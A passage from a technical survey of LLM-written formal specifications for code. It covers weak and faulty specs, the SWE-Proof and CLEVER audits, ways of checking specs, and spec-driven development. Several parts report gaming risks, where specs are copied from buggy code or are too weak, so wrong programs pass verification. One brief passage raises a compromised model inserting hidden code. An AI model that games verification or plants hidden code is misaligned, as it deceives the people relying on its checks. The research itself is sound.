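In the earlier example about common elements, replacing an implication with "if and only if" fixed the specification. Here it doesn't help, because the condition "exactly once" is wrongly placed on the right side and applies to the result instead of the input. If a number is missing from the result, the right side is false, so the clause never requires the result to contain any number. Any selection of distinct input values in ascending order passes. One test in the task file has an input with six distinct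 values, for which the specification allows 2⁶ = 64 outputs, only one of them right.

Moving the condition into its own clause repairs the specification:

```
1. for every x:  x ∈ result  ⟺  x ∈ l
2. for every x in result:  result contains x exactly once
3. result is in ascending order
```

The empty list now fails for `[5,3,5]`, because 3 is in the input but not in the result.

The coding model had received only the formal specification, with no description in words, so it met every requirement it was given. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had ones that the researchers' pipeline had translated poorly from another language.

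### Too weak and too strong at once

One specification can contain errors that need opposite repairs. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, give the example of `changeCase`, a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this contract for it, again in simplified notation:

```
requires  'A' <= c <= 'z'
ensures   if 'a' <= c <= 'z' then 'A' <= result <= 'Z'
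```

The postcondition is too weak. For the input `b` it accepts any capital letter instead of only `B`, and for a capital letter it accepts any result at all, so a function that always returned `Q` would satisfy it. The precondition is too strong because it excludes `+` and `~`, which the real function handles correctly. Fixing either error would not fix the other.

A verifier accepted this contract because the real function converts lowercase letters to uppercase. In October 2026, Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications that had passed the verifier, most of them written by six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group had no annotations at all. Only 35.6% of the 14,936 both held on most correct runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

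### SWE-Proof: specifications for real software issues

The examples so far are single functions. SWE-Proof, which Ma and colleagues published in September 2026, tests specifications on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, an existing benchmark of problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code and writes a patch. Tests that the agent never sees then check whether the patch resolves the problem.

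For each issue, the researchers built a formal specification in three systems. Nagini verifies Python code, Velvet is a verification language built on Lean, and in Lean itself an agent writes the proof. As a comparison they also wrote each specification in EARS, the structured prose that ties every requirement to a condition. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help. The table shows how many issues it resolved, judged by the hidden tests alone:

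| Help | Nagini | Velvet | Lean | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Agent writes its own specification | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| Location of the fix | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Correct specification supplied | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 97.8% |

The first and third rows repeat one figure because those runs used no specification, so a single run served for every column.

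Writing its own specification gave the agent no measurable benefit, which is consistent with the information argument. With a correct formal specification, it resolved an average of 95.1% of the issues, about 10 points more than without one. But a specification also shows which functions need to change. When the agent received only that information, it resolved 88.2% of the issues, so knowing where to make changes accounts for 3.2 points of the gain. The rest of the specification accounts for the remaining 6.9 points, or about 35 issues.

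The results on those 35 issues still overstate what a specification writer could achieve from a user's request. Ma and colleagues generated the specifications with access to the known fix, the faulty code and the hidden tests. They also checked whether a program could satisfy each specification and still fail a hidden test, and adjusted the specification accordingly. Automated auditors then tried to remove anything that disclosed more about the fix than the original report did. Even so, when a report allowed two readings, the supplied specification would normally follow the one the tests checked.

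In a few cases the report suggested the wrong fix. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, concerned the first threshold that a function returns. The user proposed capping thresholds at 1, but the developers' fix sets the first one to infinity, and the hidden test requires that value. No one could derive it from the report, so the specification had to disclose it. The researchers allowed such disclosures in 11 to 37 of the 500 specifications, depending on the system. Under Lean there were 11, too few to explain the whole gain.

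### Five properties and the problem of faithfulness

To find out what was wrong with the agent's own specifications, Ma and colleagues ran a separate experiment. The agent received only the issue and the project's code, and wrote a specification with a small program that satisfied it. Three other agents then attacked the specification, and it passed if most of them accepted it on all five properties below. The last column averages the failure rates for the three formal systems:

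| Property | Meaning | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | The preconditions exclude no input that the corrected code handles | 3.1% |
| Sound | The correct version of each function satisfies its contract | 13.1% |
| Complete | No faulty version of a function satisfies its contract | 3.9% |
| Sound axioms | Every assumption about existing code is true and concerns only code that the fix leaves alone | 1.9% |
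| Faithful | The specified functions cover all the behaviour that the issue requires | 42.5% |

About 56% of the specifications passed, ranging from 46.0% with Nagini to 61.4% with Lean.

Soundness and completeness, as defined earlier, apply to one function at a time, so faithfulness has to be a separate property. Suppose a librarian reports that both lending and returning books ignore reservations. A specification could be sound and complete for `lend` but omit the function for returns. A patch that fixed only lending would then satisfy it.

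The empty-list error would count as a failure of completeness, which was rare in this experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 usually described the functions it included well, and most of its errors were in choosing what to include. Knowing where to edit should help with that choice, and there is some sign that it did. When the agent knew the location and also wrote and verified its own formal specification, it succeeded on 91.1% of issues on average, even though success required a verified program as well as passing tests. With the location alone, it resolved 88.2%. The difference is only about 15 issues, so it may partly be chance.

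The number of functions can't explain every faithfulness failure. Only 158 of the 500 issues needed a reference specification with more than one function in any of the formal systems, and more issues than that failed on faithfulness. In some of the failures, the agent must have missed part of a single function's behaviour or described the wrong function.

Faulty specifications were more common where the patch also failed. Among the specifications that the agent wrote while fixing issues, 92.3% failed the audit when the issue remained unresolved, compared with 50.5% when the agent resolved it. These averages imply that the agent resolved roughly 97% of issues when its specification passed the audit and 75% when the specification failed. Difficult issues probably cause both kinds of failure, so this doesn't prove that faulty specifications caused the patches to fail. Many faulty specifications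 clearly did no harm, since the agent could still read the original report.

### What the tests missed

The hidden tests were themselves an incomplete specification. Ma and colleagues had an auditing agent write new tests for each of the unaided agent's patches that had passed the hidden tests. A new test counted only if the patch failed it and the developers' fix passed it. The success rate across all 500 issues fell by 26.8 points, from 85.0% to 58.2%. This means that nearly a third of the 425 patches that had passed the hidden tests failed a new one, which is more than the "quarter" given in the paper's abstract. Some of these patches may still have been acceptable, because a user might be content with behaviour that differs from the developers' choice.

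The paper concludes that formal specifications close this gap but structured prose does not. With a supplied formal specification, success fell by only 0.9 points when the program also had to pass verification. With a supplied EARS specification, it fell by 17.8 points, from 97.8% to 80.0%, when the patch also had to survive the audit.

These two figures come from different checks. The verifier compares a program with the specification, while the auditor looks for any input on which the patch and the developers' fix behave differently, including behaviour the specification may not cover. When the agent wrote its own formal specification, the check was even weaker, because the verifier used that same specification. The patches written with formal specifications were not audited in this comparison, so nobody knows how many would have failed.

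The prose results can be compared fairly with the unaided agent, because both faced the audit:

| Help | Passed the tests | Passed the tests and the audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| Agent writes its own EARS specification | 84.2% | 57.2% |
| Correct EARS specification supplied | 97.8% | 80.0% |

A correct prose specification raised the audited success rate by 21.8 points. Part of that gain comes from revealing where the fix goes, as with the formal specifications. The experiment supports the value of proof, but not the paper's claim that structured prose brings none of the improvement.

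### Correct code from a model that gets the specification wrong

A model can write a wrong specification even for a program it could have written correctly. In May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write formal specifications in Verus for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. They tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile.

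The researchers then looked at problems that have a single right output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The same model had attempted 187 of these problems in Python and solved 153. In those 153 cases, a system that asked for a specification first would have received a flawed one, even though the model could solve the problem directly. The flaw would not always spoil the program, since a specification that is only too weak still accepts correct code.

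The comparison somewhat disadvantages the specifications, because a precondition has to reject invalid inputs, while a competition program can assume that every input is valid. The specifications were often too weak to reject invalid inputs or incorrect outputs. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted all valid inputs and correct outputs for 76.6% of the problems. The rate fell to 57.8% when the specifications also had to reject everything else.

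### Specifications copied from faulty code

If the specification writer can read an existing program, the program's bugs may end up in the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all with thinking modes off, a problem description and a faulty program, without warning them about the fault. A good specification would follow the description, so the faulty program should fail against it.

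Each model wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the programs. Many of the other specifications had invalid syntax or contradicted the description. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the verifier passed the faulty program. An automatic classification attributed 111 of these false passes to specifications that matched the program's faulty behavior and 74 to specifications that were too weak. For GPT-5.5, 27 of the 33 false passes came from specifications that matched the faulty behavior. The classification agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so the split is approximate.

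The verifier rarely passed any program. It passed 6.8% of faulty programs and 18.5% of correct ones when the model received the same kind of information. At these rates, if half the programs in a collection were faulty, about 27% of those that passed would be faulty. Among faulty programs, 28% of those with no branches or loops passed, compared with 0.5% of those with nested loops. However, only 1.2% of correct programs with nested loops passed.

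Code is also easier to verify against a specification copied from it, which creates an incentive to copy. One task was to count the cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at each step, and a correct program used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded at once. When it was also given the problem description, it defined the diamond layer by layer, as the description did, and the verifier could not prove that the formula matched. The second specification was arguably better, because it defined the right answer from the problem. A system that revises specifications until they verify will tend to replace such specifications with copies.

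This error is less likely when the specification is written before the code. It matters most when an agent documents or migrates an old program, or when it rewrites the specification after a failed check.

### Errors and differences of reading in CLEVER

People also write faulty specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits all 161 problems in CLEVER, the benchmark that contains the empty-list task. Each problem has a human-written reference specification, and a model's specification counts as correct only if the model can prove it equivalent to the reference. The auditors used agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and found 80 reference specifications that were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

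In 48 of the 80, the writer had probably understood the task but made a slip in Lean, most commonly writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, a writer might intend "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" but write "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest element". No program can satisfy the second version when the list is empty. The remaining errors concerned meaning, and most often the writer had misinterpreted the description.

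In its first run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that it could prove equivalent to the reference for only 59 of the 161 problems. Its own analysis of the rest suggests that it was seldom to blame:

| Outcome for Claude's specification | Problems |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 59 |
| Different because the reference was wrong | 66 |
| Different because both were defensible readings | 22 |
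| Different because Claude's specification was wrong, or both were | 10 |
| Unfinished | 4 |

Defensible readings of the description caused more than twice as many of Claude's differences from the reference as its own errors did. Sosso and colleagues found 13 problems where the reference was sound but Claude never matched it in any run because it read the description differently. Most of these disagreements concerned edge-case inputs, such as empty lists.

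Listing the possible readings rarely recovered the writer's choice, which the description did not contain. The researchers asked Claude for every admissible reading of the 105 problems it had failed to match when given a more detailed prompt. It produced 290 specifications, and only 15 matched the reference.

Claude wrote valid specifications for up to 157 of CLEVER's 161 problems in a single run, which contrasts with the results from SWE-Proof and Verus-SpecGym. CLEVER's tasks are short and well known, and the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's judgments. The contrast suggests that models can describe small functions well but can't yet cover larger tasks reliably.

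### When a specification is worse than none

Suppose the specification is right with probability q. Let a be the system's success rate with a right specification, b its success rate with a wrong one, and d its success rate with none. On average, the specification does harm when

```
q·a + (1 − q)·b  <  d,    that is, when    q  <  (d − b) / (a − b)
```

With a = 0.95, b = 0.75 and d = 0.85, round numbers close to those from SWE-Proof, the specification has to be right more than half the time to be worth having. The value of b depends on how closely the coding model follows a wrong specification. If b falls to 0.15, the specification has to be right more than 87.5% of the time. SpecCoder showed, using altered specifications, that b can be very low for a coding model trained to rely on specifications.

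A wrong specification can also do harm that this average leaves out. For example, it can hide a guess. The request "remove duplicates" is visibly ambiguous, but a formal clause that keeps one copy of each number looks settled. Anyone who reads only the clause has no reason to ask which meaning the user intended. A model that writes code directly makes the same guess without recording it, so the specification is worse only if it replaces the request or discourages people from checking the guess.

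An error in the specification also passes to every later component. A tester that works from the original request may disagree with the coder and expose a misreading, but a tester that works from the same faulty specification is likely to repeat it. In SpecFirst, faults in the specification caused 40% of the failures examined by hand.

The most serious danger is that a wrong program can pass verification. The function that always returns an empty list had a valid proof. In the CLEVER audit, Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed references, so the proof stage did not reveal those flaws. Someone who trusts a proof more than a few tests may review a verified program less carefully, and would then be worse off than with no proof.

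Defenders of specifications can reply that an error is easier to find and fix once it is written down. A reviewer can read three clauses faster than several hundred lines of code, and correcting one clause corrects it for every agent that uses the contract, as in the Plane Battle example. Some errors also cause an immediate failure. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, found that models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of the preconditions and postconditions they wrote for C functions, but only 31.4% of the functions verified. Nearly all the errors they examined involved the verifier's notation or its rules for memory. Such errors delay the work but don't cause the verifier to accept a wrong program.

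Omissions from a specification are harder to notice than explicit errors because they leave nothing on the page. CLEVER's specifications were short and public, yet an automated check flagged only 18 of its problems as defective. A later audit found many more after agents wrote their own specifications and compared them with the reference specifications. Writing an error down therefore makes it easier to find only if someone compares the specification with an independent account of what the program should do.

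## Checking the specification against what the user wanted

An independent specification can also be wrong. A verifier can check code against a specification because both are formal, but no tool can check a specification against an intent that exists only in the user's head. Ma and colleagues accept this limit for SWE-Proof, noting that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intent expressed in ordinary language.

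### The regress objection

A system can check code against a specification, but checking the specification requires another statement of the intent, such as a set of tests, a reference specification or a reviewer's reading of the request. That statement may also be wrong and need its own check, and so on without end. On this view, a specification moves the problem of checking without solving it.

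The objection shows that no check is conclusive, but an inconclusive check can still find errors. Suppose a request has two readings, and the specification and a test each have a 70% chance of following the user's reading. If the two agree, the chance that the specification is right depends on how their errors are related:

```
independent errors:     0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²)  =  0.49 / 0.58  ≈  0.84
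always the same error:  0.7  / (0.7  + 0.3)                   =  0.70
```

If their errors are independent, the two also disagree 42% of the time, and each disagreement reveals a mistake in one of them. If they always contain the same error, they never disagree, and the test adds nothing. This is a real risk when one model writes both, since Richter and Papadakis found that models often stick to one wrong reading.

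A check can also be easier to get right than the specification. A user who can't tell whether a formula captures "remove duplicates" can usually say whether `[1,2,3,2,4]` should give `[1,3,4]`. TiCoder asks users this kind of question. The user's answer may still be wrong, but in practice it doesn't have to be checked against yet another document.

### Running a specification on examples

The simplest automatic check is to run the specification on input-output pairs known to be right or wrong. Verus specifications are logical statements that can't normally run, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that translates them into ordinary Rust functions. For each example, their evaluator first uses the verifier to try to prove that the specification gives the expected answer. If this fails, it runs the translated function instead.

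Realistic examples that the specification should reject, which are invalid inputs and wrong outputs, are harder to find than examples it should accept. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from "hacks" on Codeforces, which are inputs that one competitor designs to break another's program. If the site rejects the input, it becomes an example of an invalid input. If the site accepts the input and the program answers wrongly, the input and that answer become an example of a wrong output. Each problem had on average 21 invalid inputs and 55 wrong outputs. Without these examples, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate would have been 58.7% instead of 51.1%.

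Few projects have a supply of hacks, but mutation can create bad examples automatically. Lahiri's 2024 method mutates correct outputs. FormalBench, a set of Java problems, instead scores a specification by putting small faults into a correct program and counting how many of the faulty versions fail verification.

Misu and colleagues calculated the FormalBench score for the faulty `changeCase` contract, whose postcondition was too weak and whose precondition was too strong. It scored 0.36, compared with 0.09 for an empty specification and 0.94 for an exact one. The scores are in the right order, but they don't show what to repair. Removing the overly strong precondition fixes one of the two errors but raises the score only to 0.39. Even that gain came from a faulty version that failed because the verifier couldn't prove an unrelated range check.

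### Feedback about which clause to change

Misu and colleagues designed Spec-Harness to identify the faulty clause. It replaces the body of a function with one fixed input and one fixed output, then asks the verifier whether the specification accepts them. It attempts to prove both answers, yes and no, and counts a result only when a proof succeeds. A verifier that runs out of time therefore doesn't lower the score. The examples produce four scores:

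| Example | The specification should | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input with its correct output | Accept the output | Correct the postcondition |
| Valid input with an altered output | Reject the output | Strengthen the postcondition |
| Valid input | Accept the input | Weaken the precondition |
| Input that makes the function fail | Reject the input | Strengthen the precondition |

The `changeCase` contract accepts altered outputs and rejects some valid inputs, so its scores would show that the postcondition needs strengthening and the precondition needs weakening.

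Separate scores also reveal meaningless specifications that pass verification. Houdini, an older tool, generates many clauses from templates and deletes those the verifier can refute. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. Houdini's specifications passed verification for 94% of the methods in SpecGenBench, another set of Java problems, but only 2% did well on both postcondition scores. In 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input.

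In October 2026, Misu and colleagues let three agents call Spec-Harness while writing specifications. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Codex and VeriAct, an agent built for this task, used GPT-6.1 Sol. The table shows how often the final specification passed verification and scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition measures, using examples the agents had never seen:

| Agent | SpecGenBench, without | SpecGenBench, with | FormalBench, without | FormalBench, with |
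|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52% | 62% | 23% | 28% |
| Codex | 60% | 75% | 25% | 41% |
| VeriAct | 57% | 63% | 25% | 28% |

Both of Codex's gains were statistically significant, as was Claude Code's gain on SpecGenBench. But stronger specifications are harder to verify. On FormalBench, the share of Claude Code's specifications that passed verification fell from 68% to 45%. Across both benchmarks, Claude Code submitted 37 specifications that met the target scores but failed verification.

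The scores also only approximate a person's judgment. The 0.75 threshold matched the verdict of two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications. A more basic limit is that Spec-Harness gets its correct outputs by running an existing program. If that program has a bug, the feedback pushes the specification towards describing the buggy behaviour. For a new program, the user would have to supply the examples.

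### Searching for a wrong program that passes

Mutation produces only the kinds of mistakes its designers anticipated. Adversarial search is more flexible, because a model tries to find an incorrect program that satisfies the specification or a correct one that violates it. Ma and colleagues used both methods to build SWE-Proof.

One SWE-Proof issue concerns matplotlib, a plotting library. It cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification for the fix describes a box. Every point must lie inside the box, and each side must touch a point. Suppose the writer had forgotten the second requirement. Five of SWE-Proof's checks would then give these results:

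| Check | Required result | Result without the second requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the correct program | Passes | Passes |
| Verify the original faulty program | Fails | Fails, because some points lie outside its box |
| Change one comparison in the correct program | Fails | Fails whenever the change affects the box |
| Search for a correct program that fails | Finds none | Finds none |
| Search for a wrong program that passes | Finds none | Can find one that makes the box too large on every side |

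Only the last check can reveal the omission. Changing a comparison can't reveal it, because the altered program still takes each side of the box from one of the points, so the box may be too small but never too large.

The system runs a check to decide whether a searching model's attack has worked, rather than relying on the model's judgment alone. When a model writes a program and labels it right or wrong, the system uses the verifier to check the program against the specification and compares the result with the label. When a model attacks an axiom about existing code, the system runs the real function on the model's input. Ma and colleagues also compared each formal program with the repository's code on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

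These checks use the developers' fix and tests as a stand-in for what the user wanted, and a new request has neither. A search can still replace an abstract question that few users could answer, such as whether the box specification is complete, with a concrete one that anyone can answer, such as whether a plot with extra space around it is acceptable.

### A language model as judge

A language model can also read the request and the specification and judge whether they match. This takes less effort than collecting examples, but it misses some errors. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications. Of 191 that compiled but failed at least one example, the model approved 49, or 25.7%. A different judge might do better, since this one had to find its own mistakes. The comparison includes only errors that the examples exposed, so both methods may have missed others.

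A model used as a judge can also report too many errors. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) tested how well models could detect errors in generated specifications for interfaces that let people explore "what if" questions. The models were right on 64% of 405 questions, and they reported errors more often than people did.

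Running examples avoids this kind of misjudgment but can leave a specification unclassified. Wang and colleagues compared an automatic, test-based classification with human analysis on 50 specifications from each of three models, and the automatic method left more of the specifications unclassified.

Models could write the examples, and running them could determine the result, as in SWE-Proof. This check would still miss errors that the examples don't cover. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) had agents write test suites for 165 applications from detailed specifications. Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, 96.1% of its tests were valid, but its suites caught only 55.5% of the programs that broke a single requirement. GPT-6 Astra's suites caught 50.1%.

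In one case, the specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the faulty program ignored all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one path, so the faulty program passed. Letting agents run the correct program didn't raise their scores, which suggests that their main difficulty was thinking of inputs that expose faults, rather than predicting the right outputs. The task was to test code, but a model choosing examples to test a specification probably has the same difficulty.

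### Rebuilding the code from the specification

Reconstruction tests a specification by using it. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, applied this to 72 code changes that developers at Meta had made by conversing with a coding agent. Their July 2026 system works in five steps:

1. A model reads the conversation and the finished change, and writes a specification in plain language. It includes names and technical details only where an agent couldn't discover them from the project.
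2. In separate runs, the same model extracts tests and yes-or-no conditions from the session, without using the specification.
3. A new agent receives the specification and the project as it was before the change, and writes the code again.
4. The system grades the new code against the tests, the conditions and the original change.
5. If the grade is below the maximum, a model revises the specification. This can happen three times, and the system keeps the version with the best grade.

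The grade, from 0 to 6, is

```
3 × (share of tests passed) + 2 × (share of conditions met) + (1 if the code fits the intent as a whole)
```

The specifications averaged 5.06, compared with 4.23 for the summaries the developers wrote for reviewers. In one session, a cleanup tool had to report a failed read separately from a failed deletion. The summary left this out, and the agent working from it merged the two. After revision, the specifications' average rose to 5.74. Part of that gain may be luck, because the system kept the best of several attempts and scores vary between runs.

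Paltenghi and Chandra also ran the tests and conditions on code that should fail. The table shows how often each type of code passed:

| Code | Passed all conditions | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original change | 100% | 100% |
| About half of the change removed | 47.0% | 42.4% |
| Project before the change | 0% | 58.0% |
| Change from an unrelated task | 1.4% | 51.4% |

The first row is 100% because the researchers kept only tasks whose original code passed. The conditions separate good code from bad fairly well, but the tests, which make up half the score, often do not. In 58% of the tasks, an agent that changed nothing would have earned 3 of the 6 points.

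The reconstruction test also rewards copying, because a specification that contained the whole program would allow a perfect rebuild without explaining anything. When Paltenghi and Chandra encouraged the model to keep implementation details, the average grade rose to 5.55, but 62.6% of the change's distinctive names and values appeared word for word in the specification. The test therefore needs a second measure, such as length, to favour specifications that people can read.

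The most serious gap in reconstruction is that it treats the original code as correct. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicates and wants every repeated number dropped entirely, so that `[1,2,3,2,4]` becomes `[1,3,4]`, but the agent writes a program that keeps one copy of each number. A specification of that program says to keep one copy. A second agent writes a program from the specification, the two programs match, and the specification passes. The conversation could reveal the mistake, but only if the user noticed it and complained. Reconstruction can show that a specification describes the code well enough to replace it, but not that the code does what the user wanted.

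### Whether people can review specifications

If automatic checks can't determine what the user wanted, people have to read the specification. Monperrus (2026) makes a strong case for this in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, where a model wrote a 926-word specification of a coding agent and Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6, built the agent from it. That agent then built another from the same specification. Monperrus concludes that code is disposable and that specification review should replace code review as the main quality check.

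The experiment shows that a short specification can be enough to produce working programs, but not that people can find a specification's errors by reading it. Monperrus still inspected both programs by hand. The article's test for completeness also requires someone to read the generated code and check whether the specification describes each tool call and error condition.

Long specifications are also hard for users to check. Monperrus recommends at most 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. The median specification in TestSuiteBench, which had to be detailed enough to build and test a whole application, was about 5,600 words. Attractor, a project that publishes only its specification, has one of about 34,900 words. At Monperrus's rate of 926 words in five minutes, reading it once would take about three hours, not counting the time needed to compare distant sections for contradictions.

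Changing the notation may not make a specification easier to check. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether every plan that satisfied a formal specification would win a game of capture the flag for a robot team. Participants saw the specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Neither the format nor the complexity of the specifications had a significant effect.

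The average score was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, and they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed their team to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly. The task was unusual, since it required people to imagine every possible plan on a game board, and the specifications weren't presented as the work of a language model. Still, a tendency to approve is particularly dangerous in a reviewer, because it lets incomplete specifications through.

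Trained reviewers may do better on short contracts. The two raters who helped validate Spec-Harness, doctoral students with seven years of Java experience, agreed closely on which specifications were complete. They could still both have been wrong, and Lahiri had found weak specifications among those that reviewers labelled strong.

People also seem to trust plausible text from models. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people who used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Taking part in planning and execution helped users correct faulty plans and mistakes, but plausible plans could mislead them into trusting wrong results. On some tasks, letting users edit the plan made it worse.

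Asking people whether they like a specification doesn't measure whether they notice its mistakes. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 participants compared requirements with versions that a model had revised. They rated the revisions higher for readability, clarity and how well they matched what the participants meant. These ratings are evidence of preference and some evidence that the revisions matched users' intent, but a reader can prefer a fluent sentence that leaves out a requirement.

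None of these three studies measured how often people find errors in specifications that models write for code. The claim that reading specifications can replace reading code is therefore mostly untested.

Even a perfect reader of the specification would miss some problems, because a program can satisfy every clause and still do something that no clause mentions, such as send data to a third party. Monperrus describes an extreme case, based on Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that a compromised compiler can insert code that appears in no source file. A compromised model could similarly insert hidden code into every program it generates, even when the specification is harmless.

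### Specifications for people who don't program

A specification is easier to judge when it refers to things the user can see. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for people who build web applications by chatting with an agent and don't read the code. Users click on parts of the running application to complete a sentence of the form "When I take this action, these parts update". An ordinary program translates the sentence into queries about the code.

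In one example, an online shop displays "Discount applied!" after a customer enters a promotional code, but the total stays the same. The user states that clicking "Apply" must update the total based on the promotional code. FlowCheck checks whether the click can change the total, whether it does so on every path through the program, and whether the new total depends on the promotional code. The shop fails because its program calculates the discount but never displays or saves the result.

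Even this simple rule contains a mistake. The total should stay the same if a customer enters an invalid code, so a correct shop would also have a path that doesn't update the total, and it would fail under FlowCheck's definitions. Users can add a condition that limits the rule to valid codes, but they have to notice that it needs one.

In August 2026, Vir and colleagues reported that FlowCheck found all 30 faults they had inserted into four applications. Among the language models asked to look for bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, finding 26. With the most detailed prompt, models sometimes found an inserted fault and then dismissed it as intentional. But the researchers had already written rules for FlowCheck that the faults would break, while the models received only a description of each application. The result shows that FlowCheck enforces its rules reliably, but it doesn't show whether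 users would think of the right rules.

FlowCheck also checks where a value comes from, but generally not the calculation that produces it. A shop that raised the price by 20% instead of lowering it could pass. Vir and colleagues found 23 failures in applications that agents had built without inserted faults, and the rules could fully express 11 of them. The researchers haven't yet tested the tool with users, so it is unknown whether people without programming experience can write rules that match what they want.

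## Keeping specification and code in agreement over time

The sixth premise in the case for specifications is that they stay current. Most of the experiments described so far can't test this because they ended after grading the program a model wrote from a specification. Evidence about longer use comes mainly from spec-driven development, in which developers and coding agents first write a specification, usually in plain language, and the agents then build the software from it.

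The practice is recent and has spread fast. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, and 92% of the files dated from 2026. One automated app generator produced 13,749 of those repositories, so fewer teams use the method than the total suggests.

### From constitution to code

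Spec Kit, a free toolkit from GitHub, divides the work among four main files, each of which feeds the next. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* illustrates them with Taskify, an imaginary program for planning a team's work:

| File | Contents in the Taskify example | Role in later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Validate all user input; document all code | Every later step has to respect it |
| Specification | Five users, three sample projects, no login at first | The agent writes the plan from it |
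| Plan | A Postgres database and drag-and-drop boards | The agent writes the task list from it |
| Tasks | Pieces of work, each listed after those it depends on | The agent carries them out and writes the code |

Three further commands look for problems. Before planning, "clarify" asks the user about anything unclear and adds the answers to the specification. Before coding, "analyze" reports conflicts among the specification, plan and tasks. After coding, "converge" compares the code with all three files and adds tasks for any gaps.

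The single specification p in the earlier notation has become a chain:

```
request → specification → plan → tasks → code
```

A model performs each step, so each step can lose a requirement or invent one.

### How long a specification lasts

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes three levels of spec-driven development (*Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, 2025). At the first, a team writes a specification for one task and then sets it aside. At the second, the team maintains the specification alongside the code. At the third, the team edits only the specification and has a model regenerate the code.

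Suppose a website logs users out after 30 minutes, as its specification requires, and the team later decides on 60. If the team has discarded the specification, a programmer changes the code, and there is no specification left to contradict it. If the team maintains the specification, somebody has to change both the specification and the code. If the team regenerates the code from the specification, it changes the specification to 60 and a model writes the program again.

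Regeneration prevents the code from moving ahead of the specification, because nobody edits the code by hand. Tessl, a start-up whose tool works this way, puts a comment at the top of each generated file forbidding edits. However, a specification usually allows many programs, and regeneration may produce a different one each time. When Böckeler generated code repeatedly from the same Tessl specification, the results varied, and a more detailed specification made them more repeatable. Regenerating the code to change the timeout could therefore also alter behaviour that the specification left open.

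Böckeler compares this with model-driven development, an older method in which ordinary programs generated code from models expressed as diagrams or in small formal languages. It never caught on for business software because it was rigid and created too much extra work. But the generators produced the same code from the same model every time, and tools could check the models for errors. Böckeler worries that regenerating code with a language model could combine the old rigidity with new unpredictability.

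Teams that keep their specifications still have to decide how to update them. Spec Kit's *Spec Persistence Models* describes three options and leaves the choice to the team:

- Treat each finished specification as a historical record and write a new one for every change. Related decisions may then end up scattered across many folders.
- Change the specification first and derive the plan and tasks from it again. The reasons behind technical choices may disappear with the old plan.
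- Let changes start in any file, then bring the others into line by hand. If somebody forgets, the files silently disagree.

Most existing software has no specification. In *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project*, GitHub advises teams to specify only the next change rather than the whole system. This saves work, but leaves most of the system's behaviour recorded only in code.

### What teams actually do

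Agarwal and colleagues drew on 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, interviews with 21 practitioners between May and September 2026, and 36,890 specification files from 266 repositories. Eight of the interviewees had built and released spec-driven tools. To exclude homework and brief trials, the researchers required each repository to have at least ten GitHub stars (user bookmarks) and at least ten recorded changes to its specifications. OpenSpec and Spec Kit supplied 89% of the files, with 78% from OpenSpec alone, so the repository figures may not apply to other tools.

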